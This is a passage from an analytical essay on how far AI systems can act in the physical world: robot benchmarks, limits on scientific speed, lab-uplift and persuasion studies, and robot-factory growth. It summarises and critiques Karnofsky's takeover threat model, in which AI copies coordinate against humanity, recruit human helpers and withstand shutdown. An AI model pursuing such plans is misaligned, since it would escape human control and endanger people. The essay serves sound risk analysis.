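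People did well with the same robot, so the robot can't explain these results. Dexterity can't explain them either, because the robot has none. Noticing an absence and planning a route around a wall are cognitive tasks, so these failures count even if the definition of AGI excludes physical work, as does the café manager's order of eggs. The scores are a year old, and newer models navigate better in tests by Berman and colleagues.

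*Butter-Bench* also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained specifically to reason about robots and their surroundings. It succeeded in 27% of its attempts, fewer than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't seem to improve practical intelligence much. The evidence for that is weak, because each model made only 30 attempts, and the difference between 8 successes and 12 could easily be chance. Sharrock and colleagues also point out that Google DeepMind's report doesn't specify which Gemini model the robotics version started from, and that the robotics model's response times suggest it was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. If so, the training may have improved a weaker model, but not enough to match a stronger one.

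Andon Labs doesn't make any of these models, so *Butter-Bench* is more independent than most tests of robots. However, the company has worked with Anthropic on another test, in which models fly a drone.

### How much depends on the controls

In Anthropic's robot-dog experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 worked quickly, and most of its work was programming. A researcher typed the first instruction and approved each command but didn't help with the programming. Ilie and colleagues write that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. The model's speed is therefore good evidence that general programming ability transfers to robots.

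The comparison with people is rougher. Each team had only four people and a single day. Ilie and colleagues report that the organisers eventually gave the team without Claude a hint about connecting to the robot, so it would otherwise have taken even longer. But its members were used to working with Claude every day, and people who had never relied on it might have coped better. The team without Claude was faster than its rivals at writing a control program and at tracking the robot's position.

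The later experiments of Berman and colleagues, also at Anthropic, are more systematic. They used the same tasks and instructions for every model, and they varied how directly the model controlled the robot:

| What the language model did | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose every movement of a simulated arm | Completed between 0 and 5.5% of kitchen tasks |
| Wrote a program to balance a simulated robot dog | The best programs kept it standing for nearly two seconds |
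| Steered a simulated robot dog that already had a walking controller | The best model scored 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Supervised a VLA that was controlling the arm | Did far better than alone, but worse than the VLA without a supervisor |

Each Claude generation tended to do better than the last when it had a ready-made controller. Progress was less consistent when the models controlled the joints directly, and some new models were no better than the ones they replaced. But even when they didn't finish the task, newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones.

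On 40 familiar tasks, the VLA did better alone than under a language model's supervision, because the language models kept overruling sound suggestions. Berman and colleagues then created three new tasks that the VLA could not complete at all. Several language models succeeded in some attempts by correcting it, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. The VLA could produce the movements and the language model could detect when they were wrong for the task, so together they could do things that neither could reliably do alone. However, each model had only 36 attempts at the new tasks.

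Most of this took place in simulation, but trials with a real robot dog went wrong in similar ways. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way because it appeared to the left of a marker in the middle of the picture. The bin was straight ahead, and the dog caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the dog towards a glass door because the door reflected the table it was supposed to find. No model completed a lap of the office corridors, whatever help it had.

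### Unfamiliar rooms and an unfamiliar robot

A robot that folds laundry in the laboratory where it learned may be useless in a home. When Physical Intelligence introduced an earlier model, π0.5, it acknowledged that developers typically designed impressive demonstrations for a specific environment and often collected data in the same room where the test took place. Results from places where the robot was not trained are therefore more useful.

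Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away, opening furniture or wiping up a spill. π0.7 did much better than the company's two previous models. Across their experiments, Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% for tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80% for new tasks or for tasks on a robot that had never performed them.

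Longer tasks still needed a person. Asking π0.7 just to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked, so someone gave it step-by-step instructions, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then used these instructions to train a planner, which replaced the person and did roughly as well. Nobody had to steer the robot to demonstrate the movements, but a person did have to supply the order of the steps, which ought to be the easiest part of the task for a language model.

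Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to fold a T-shirt with a large pair of industrial arms. The training data included no laundry folding with these arms, only with smaller and lighter ones. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had steered robots for an average of 375 hours, tried the same task for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. The model also departed from the usual movements in the recordings. People steering the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above, which suited the bigger arms.

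The robot's arms are heavy and awkward for precise work. If expert operators fail a fifth of the time on their first attempts, a 20% failure rate for the model may be largely due to the arms. But an operator would probably improve over an afternoon, while π0.7 learns nothing from its attempts unless engineers train it again.

The company that sells the model produced all of these results and chose the tasks. Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't be sure which tasks are new to π0.7, because its training data is so large that it may include similar ones. Outsiders have tested dexterity at a table more than work around a home. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes RoboArena, a shared leaderboard with experiments on real robots, but explains that tests of mobile robots take a great deal of time to build and run.

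### Whether general ability transfers

These experiments could mean that general models already have most of what physical skill requires and mainly need a connection to a body. They could also mean that physical skill needs its own data and training, however intelligent the model is in other ways.

The best evidence for transfer is that general models have become better at using robots without anyone focusing on robotics. Claude went from being unable to connect to a robot dog to programming it in minutes. GPT-6 Astra, another general-purpose model, also did fairly well on the *RoboARC* puzzles, although the simulator helped it somewhat with gripping.

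The case for separate training rests on what small specialised models can do. π0.7 has only about five billion parameters and folds shirts, while much larger general models can hardly put a plate on a stove when they have to choose each movement themselves. The variety of the robot data also matters. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of the robot data and retrained the model, it did much worse at new tasks than a version that had lost a random fifth. Customers who buy a general robot model apparently still need their own data, since the service Physical Intelligence launched in October 2026 invites them to upload recordings and fine-tune the model for their robots.

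Both readings seem right about different parts of the task. General training helps a great deal with deciding what to do, but much less with how to move. One experiment by Ai and colleagues separates the two. Their recordings showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way. π0.7 could do the reverse only when given pictures of the intended result, which came from an image generator trained mostly on internet data. It still learned the movements from the robot data.

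A cleaner test of transfer would keep the robot, the controls and the robot data fixed, and change only the model's general training. If physical performance rose with scores in mathematics and programming, that would favour transfer, whereas flat performance would favour separate training. *Butter-Bench* and the experiments of Berman and colleagues keep the robot fixed and vary the model, but companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether a newer model did better because it was more intelligent or because it was trained on more material about robots. A developer could distinguish these explanations by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes such material.

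A stricter test would use a machine for which no recordings exist. Berman and colleagues came close with a new simulated game, loosely based on pinball, in which the model uses a set of flippers to keep a ball in the air. All the models played badly when they chose each movement directly, even though the game paused while they decided. Several did better when they could write a program to play the game, and newer Claude models improved more between attempts than older ones did. So their general ability transferred, but through programming, which they were already good at.

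A general model could go further and train a controller itself. Berman and colleagues gave models a simulator, a graphics processor and up to four hours to teach a robot to stand through trial and error. The more advanced models did reasonably well with a robot dog, but none succeeded with a humanoid. If this method becomes reliable, physical skill will still need its own data, but the general model will generate that data and run the training without human help. Such a model might fail with an unfamiliar robot arm in its first minute and succeed by the end of the week, so a test of its physical skill would have to specify whether it may train a new controller.

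## What a system without a body can bring about

A model that could train its own robot controllers would still need robots, which for now people make, own and repair. The size of this limit matters to anyone who uses "superintelligent" to mark a level of power or danger. A weak superintelligence is far less worrying than a full one if a system without a body can never have much effect on the world, but if it can have nearly as much effect, calling it "weak" dangerously understates the risk.

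For this purpose, it doesn't matter whose skill produces the effect. If the expert who cannot tie a knot hires a sailor to moor a boat, the boat stays where the expert wanted it.

### The case that a system doesn't need a body

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the blog's writer, Holden Karnofsky, argues that AI systems could overpower humanity without having bodies, and even without being more intelligent than people. He assumes that they meet the remote-worker standard and, for the sake of argument, that they cooperate against humanity. He sets aside why they might do so. The argument then runs as follows:

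1. Developing a human-level system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it.
2. Whoever develops the first such system could therefore use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky puts the number at several hundred million copies, each running for about a year.
3. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and something like 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.
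4. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to use them more efficiently, so their number could grow into the billions.
5. A group with human skills, about as large as humanity and trying to disempower it, would threaten civilisation.

Karnofsky responds to the objection that these systems have no bodies by arguing that they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money from research and trading. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and says we would be right to worry about such a group.

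The number of copies is uncertain because it comes from a forecast for about 2036, and it would be lower if the systems reason at length before they answer, since each copy would then need more computing power. But even a hundredth of that number would be several million expert workers. The fourth step is weaker. Traders often profit at other traders' expense, so millions of copies couldn't all earn what a successful trader earns now. They would also drive down the price of any remote work they did.

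In Karnofsky's comparison, the people on another planet have their own farms and power stations, so nobody on Earth can cut off their food or electricity. AI systems, however, run on computers that people on Earth power and repair. Karnofsky accepts that the possibility of a shutdown would make things harder for the AI systems, but he doubts that it would stop a large population of them. His comparison is a good argument that a group can have great influence through the internet alone, but it assumes that the group already has its own means of survival.

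Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* also describes a system without a body. His "powerful AI", which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats the definition and says that this is the level of AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him, so in his view a system can reach the dangerous level without a body.

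Amodei's main example of what such a system could do is biological research. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and has them done, either by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. He therefore rejects the idea that AI can only analyse data that people collect. Senior scientists often do little of the lab work themselves but are still considered important to the result.

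### What intelligence can't hurry

Amodei doesn't believe that such a system would transform the world overnight. He borrows an idea from economics, that adding more of one thing helps only until something else runs short. An air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. By analogy, he asks how much extra intelligence would help with a given task, and names several things that could run short instead:

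- The speed of the physical world. Cells take days to grow, and studies of people can take decades.
- Data. Biologists often lack clear measurements that isolate the effect they want to study.
- Complexity. It is hard to change one part of human metabolism without affecting others.
- Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws, which no amount of intelligence can change.

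Waiting for experiments can limit how much a fast system speeds up a project. Suppose waiting takes up a share *w* of the project's time, and the system does everything else *s* times faster than people. The project then takes *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s* of the original time. If waiting takes up half the time, the project can go at most twice as fast, however fast the system is. A tenfold speedup is possible only if waiting takes up less than a tenth of the time, or if the system can also reduce the waiting by needing fewer experiments or running many at once.

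Amodei guesses that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He estimates that about one major discovery a year has driven more than half of past progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, a large number of AI researchers could pursue them in parallel.

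The CRISPR example is less convincing than it looks, because an idea often seems obvious only after somebody has shown that it works. A researcher in 1990 would have had to pick CRISPR out from many other bacterial curiosities that led nowhere and are now forgotten.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The first would average at least 100 years of progress a year, but the two opinions are consistent if experiments delay results without permanently limiting the rate of progress. A system might start thousands of projects at once and have almost nothing to show for the first year, because each project needs several rounds of experiments, one after another. Many results could then arrive together.

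In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe similar limits on any superintelligence. The physical world runs in real time, so if nobody can simulate an organism or an economy accurately enough, the system has to wait and observe the real one. Building things also takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible with the space and energy available. Genewein and colleagues warn that it is still hard to say from these limits whether a particular achievement, such as curing ageing, is possible.

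They also describe an "embodied bottleneck". A system may invent new scientific concepts at digital speed, but it has to test them against the physical world before it can rely on them. If superintelligence requires such concepts, AI may improve only as fast as experimental science. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) adds that most hypotheses will fail, so much of the time even a superintelligence spends waiting for results will go to wrong ones. A system that is better at science should propose fewer wrong hypotheses, but nobody knows how many fewer.

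These limits complicate Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They give the example of tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and a system that does better in a year or less. If the problem requires a three-year experiment, no system can solve it in one year. The word "virtually" allows for some exceptions, but a good deal of medicine and ecology involves experiments this long. Their definition of superintelligence also covers all "domains of human interest and activity", whereas their definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, and they leave robotics outside the scope of the report. It is therefore unclear whether their superintelligence must be able to do physical work, such as mending a roof.

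Physical work can also delay the arrival of a superintelligence that never has to do any. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this with a quantity called physical headroom:

*F* = computing capacity available when the software is ready for AGI ÷ computing capacity that AGI requires

The required capacity then grows exponentially as the system becomes more capable, while people need time to build chip factories and power stations. In the model's examples, a headroom of 8 means that hardware never limits the software. With a headroom of 2, there is enough hardware for AGI, but a shortage slows progress to superintelligence. With a headroom of 0.75, a shortage delays both. These figures are illustrative and don't predict which case will apply.

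Some sceptics raise a broader doubt, that intelligence beyond the human level might add very little power. They compare intelligence with opposable thumbs. Having more dexterous hands than chimpanzees has helped people dominate the planet, but a robot with a thousand perfect hands would hardly threaten humanity. People may already have had most of the benefit of intelligence too. In a room that contains only toy bricks, a person can build things that a chimpanzee can't, but a superintelligence couldn't build much more than a person could.

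The room of bricks example works only because the room contains so little. Extra intelligence is similarly limited in noughts and crosses, where any adult who has learned the game properly can avoid losing to the best player. The physical world offers far more to discover, and companies still pay for more and better researchers, which would make little sense if extra thinking had stopped being useful. Still, the example shows that a thinker may need something besides thought, as Amodei's pilots need planes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observes that even an optimal reasoner would have to do experiments and could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player who starts with only a king, for example, can't beat a competent opponent.

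### People as the hands

A system that relies on people to act for it needs them to be both able and willing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advice enables beginners to do skilled physical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a set of biology tasks without human guidance. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

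Four people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it, so they had far fewer successes to compare than they expected.

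After seeing the results, they combined the data from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. The estimate suggested that AI made success in a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish. So AI probably helped, but a large benefit is unlikely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do the physical steps.

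AI seems to help beginners more when the work is on a screen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The tasks and participants were different, so the contrast doesn't measure how much harder physical work is. But it suggests that AI's success with written problems is a poor guide to how well beginners will do in a laboratory with its help.

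Amodei imagines an AI that directs trained scientists, which the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't test. Its participants were beginners who decided for themselves what to ask, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A system with money doesn't need to teach a beginner to do an experiment if it can hire someone who already knows how. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and a newer one that could watch through a camera might give much better advice.

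As for willingness, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters who had helped choose the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours.

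Debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI moved them another 4.6 points. In the last experiment, AI and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to get people to give their own money to the charity Save the Children, and AI was more than three times as effective.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. That limit wouldn't apply to a system sending messages on the internet, but a system that had to persuade somebody aloud might lose much of its advantage.

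The donations are better evidence of influence than changed opinions are, because people gave up something of value. But giving money to a well-known charity takes a minute and carries no risk, so the result doesn't show that AI could persuade people to work for it for months or to do something they thought was wrong. For most physical work, AI might only need to pay people, as AI agents already do for errands and café shifts.

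Refusal matters more when many people refuse together. If one electrician turns down a job, the system can ask another, but that doesn't help if a government forbids the work or the banks close the system's accounts. A system that acts through people is powerful as long as they don't know or don't mind what the work is for, and much weaker once they organise against it. The system doesn't need anyone's agreement to use equipment it controls directly, but the owners can disconnect that equipment, and somebody still has to maintain it.

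### From directing workers to replacing them

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, consider how AI could go from depending on human workers to doing without them. They call the paper, published by the research organisation Forethought, a "rough research note" and describe three stages:

1. AI-directed human labour. Workers wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time. It also reorganises factories and coordinates large projects. None of this requires better robots.
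2. Fully autonomous robot factories. Machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. No robot has to copy itself, because one factory can make parts for the machines in another, as long as the whole network can reproduce.
3. Nanotechnology. Very small machines build a wide range of structures. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to be faster because small objects generally take less time to build.

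They expect this process to start later than the rapid improvement of AI software and to go more slowly at first. Developers can run millions of copies of a trained system almost immediately, but manufacturing millions of robots would take years, even from a perfect design.

One estimate is that physical output could grow about tenfold in the stage when AI directs human labour. Better advice would make workers about twice as productive, better organisation would triple output again, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gives twelve, rounded down to ten.

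The factor for office workers looks slightly high. If everyone in the 37% of American jobs that Dingel and Neiman counted as possible from home took manual work, the rest of the workforce would grow from 63% of the total to 100%, or to about 1.6 times its size. With that correction alone, the total would still be nearly ten. A bigger problem is that the factors may overlap, since a well-run firm is productive partly because its workers are. Ten times the output would also require far more steel, machinery and electricity, and workers might reject constant monitoring, which Davidson and Hadshar admit could take away some of their freedom. But even a threefold increase would be an enormous effect for a system without a body.

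The number of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively suggest that robot factories with today's physical technology but unlimited AI thinking could double it in about a year. Robots should also become cheaper as factories gain experience, and if they become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Judging by other industries, Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

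Suppose the first doubling takes exactly a year and the growth rate increases in steps. Their range then has the following consequences:

| Doublings in robot numbers before the growth rate doubles | Time until robots can double in under a week | Number of robots by then, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2 years | 64 times as many |
| 3 | About 6 years | About 260,000 times as many |
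| 5 | About 10 years | About a billion times as many |

The last row is hard to believe because, even if the process began with only a million robots, it would end with more than 100,000 for every person alive. Materials, energy or uses for more robots would very probably run out first. If factories learn more slowly, they must build more robots before they become fast, so growth is more likely to stop well before weekly doubling.

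Davidson and Hadshar assume that shortages won't stop the growth, because economies have so far found substitutes or used resources more efficiently. But past economies grew far more slowly, so they had much longer to adapt. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, returns to the case for weekly doubling and discusses limits from natural resources.

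Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual maximum speed. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days in good conditions, which shows that something with a brain can reproduce that quickly. But flies, unlike robots, don't need chip factories to reproduce, and Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that flies may be too simple for the comparison. They also assume that people don't choose to stop the process, and that robots eventually outdo the best workers at every manual task, although today's models still struggle to thread a rope through a hole.

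### Three thresholds

Disputes about whether a system without a body could be powerful often confuse three thresholds:

- Cognitive superiority, when a system thinks better than people do.
- Physical influence, when its decisions change the physical world on a large scale, whoever or whatever carries them out.
- Independence from human labour, when it could keep itself running, and replace its own hardware, without anyone working for it.

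A system doesn't have to reach them in this order. A simple program that controls a dam has physical influence without being intelligent, and weeds survive without human labour although they can't think. The superintelligent oracle in the Metaculus question would have cognitive superiority, but it would have physical influence only if people acted on its answers.

A system does not need a body of its own to surpass people cognitively or to influence the physical world. To be independent of people, however, it needs machines that can replace broken servers and keep power stations running. A system that controls enough of these machines has a body in every sense that matters here, even if they don't look like one.

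The experiments cover only physical influence, and only small parts of it. Hackenburg and colleagues show that AI can get people to part with money, and Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that its advice can replace practical skill. Neither tested a system that was superior to people in general. The limits described by Amodei and by Genewein and colleagues affect how quickly influence can grow, but they don't keep it small. For independence, there are only estimates, such as Davidson and Hadshar's, because nobody has built an industrial system that runs and reproduces without people.

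Karnofsky's argument therefore better supports the claim that AI systems could gain influence than the claim that they could defeat humanity. To defeat everyone and survive, they would need to run without people, or have enough people willing to keep working for them. A system without a body can count as "superintelligent" if the word means able to do enormous damage, but not if it means able to do without humanity, at least until machines can do the maintenance. Until then, dependence on people offers some protection, because a system that needs electricity next year has a reason to keep the engineers alive, but it offers none against a system whose plans don't require it to last that long.
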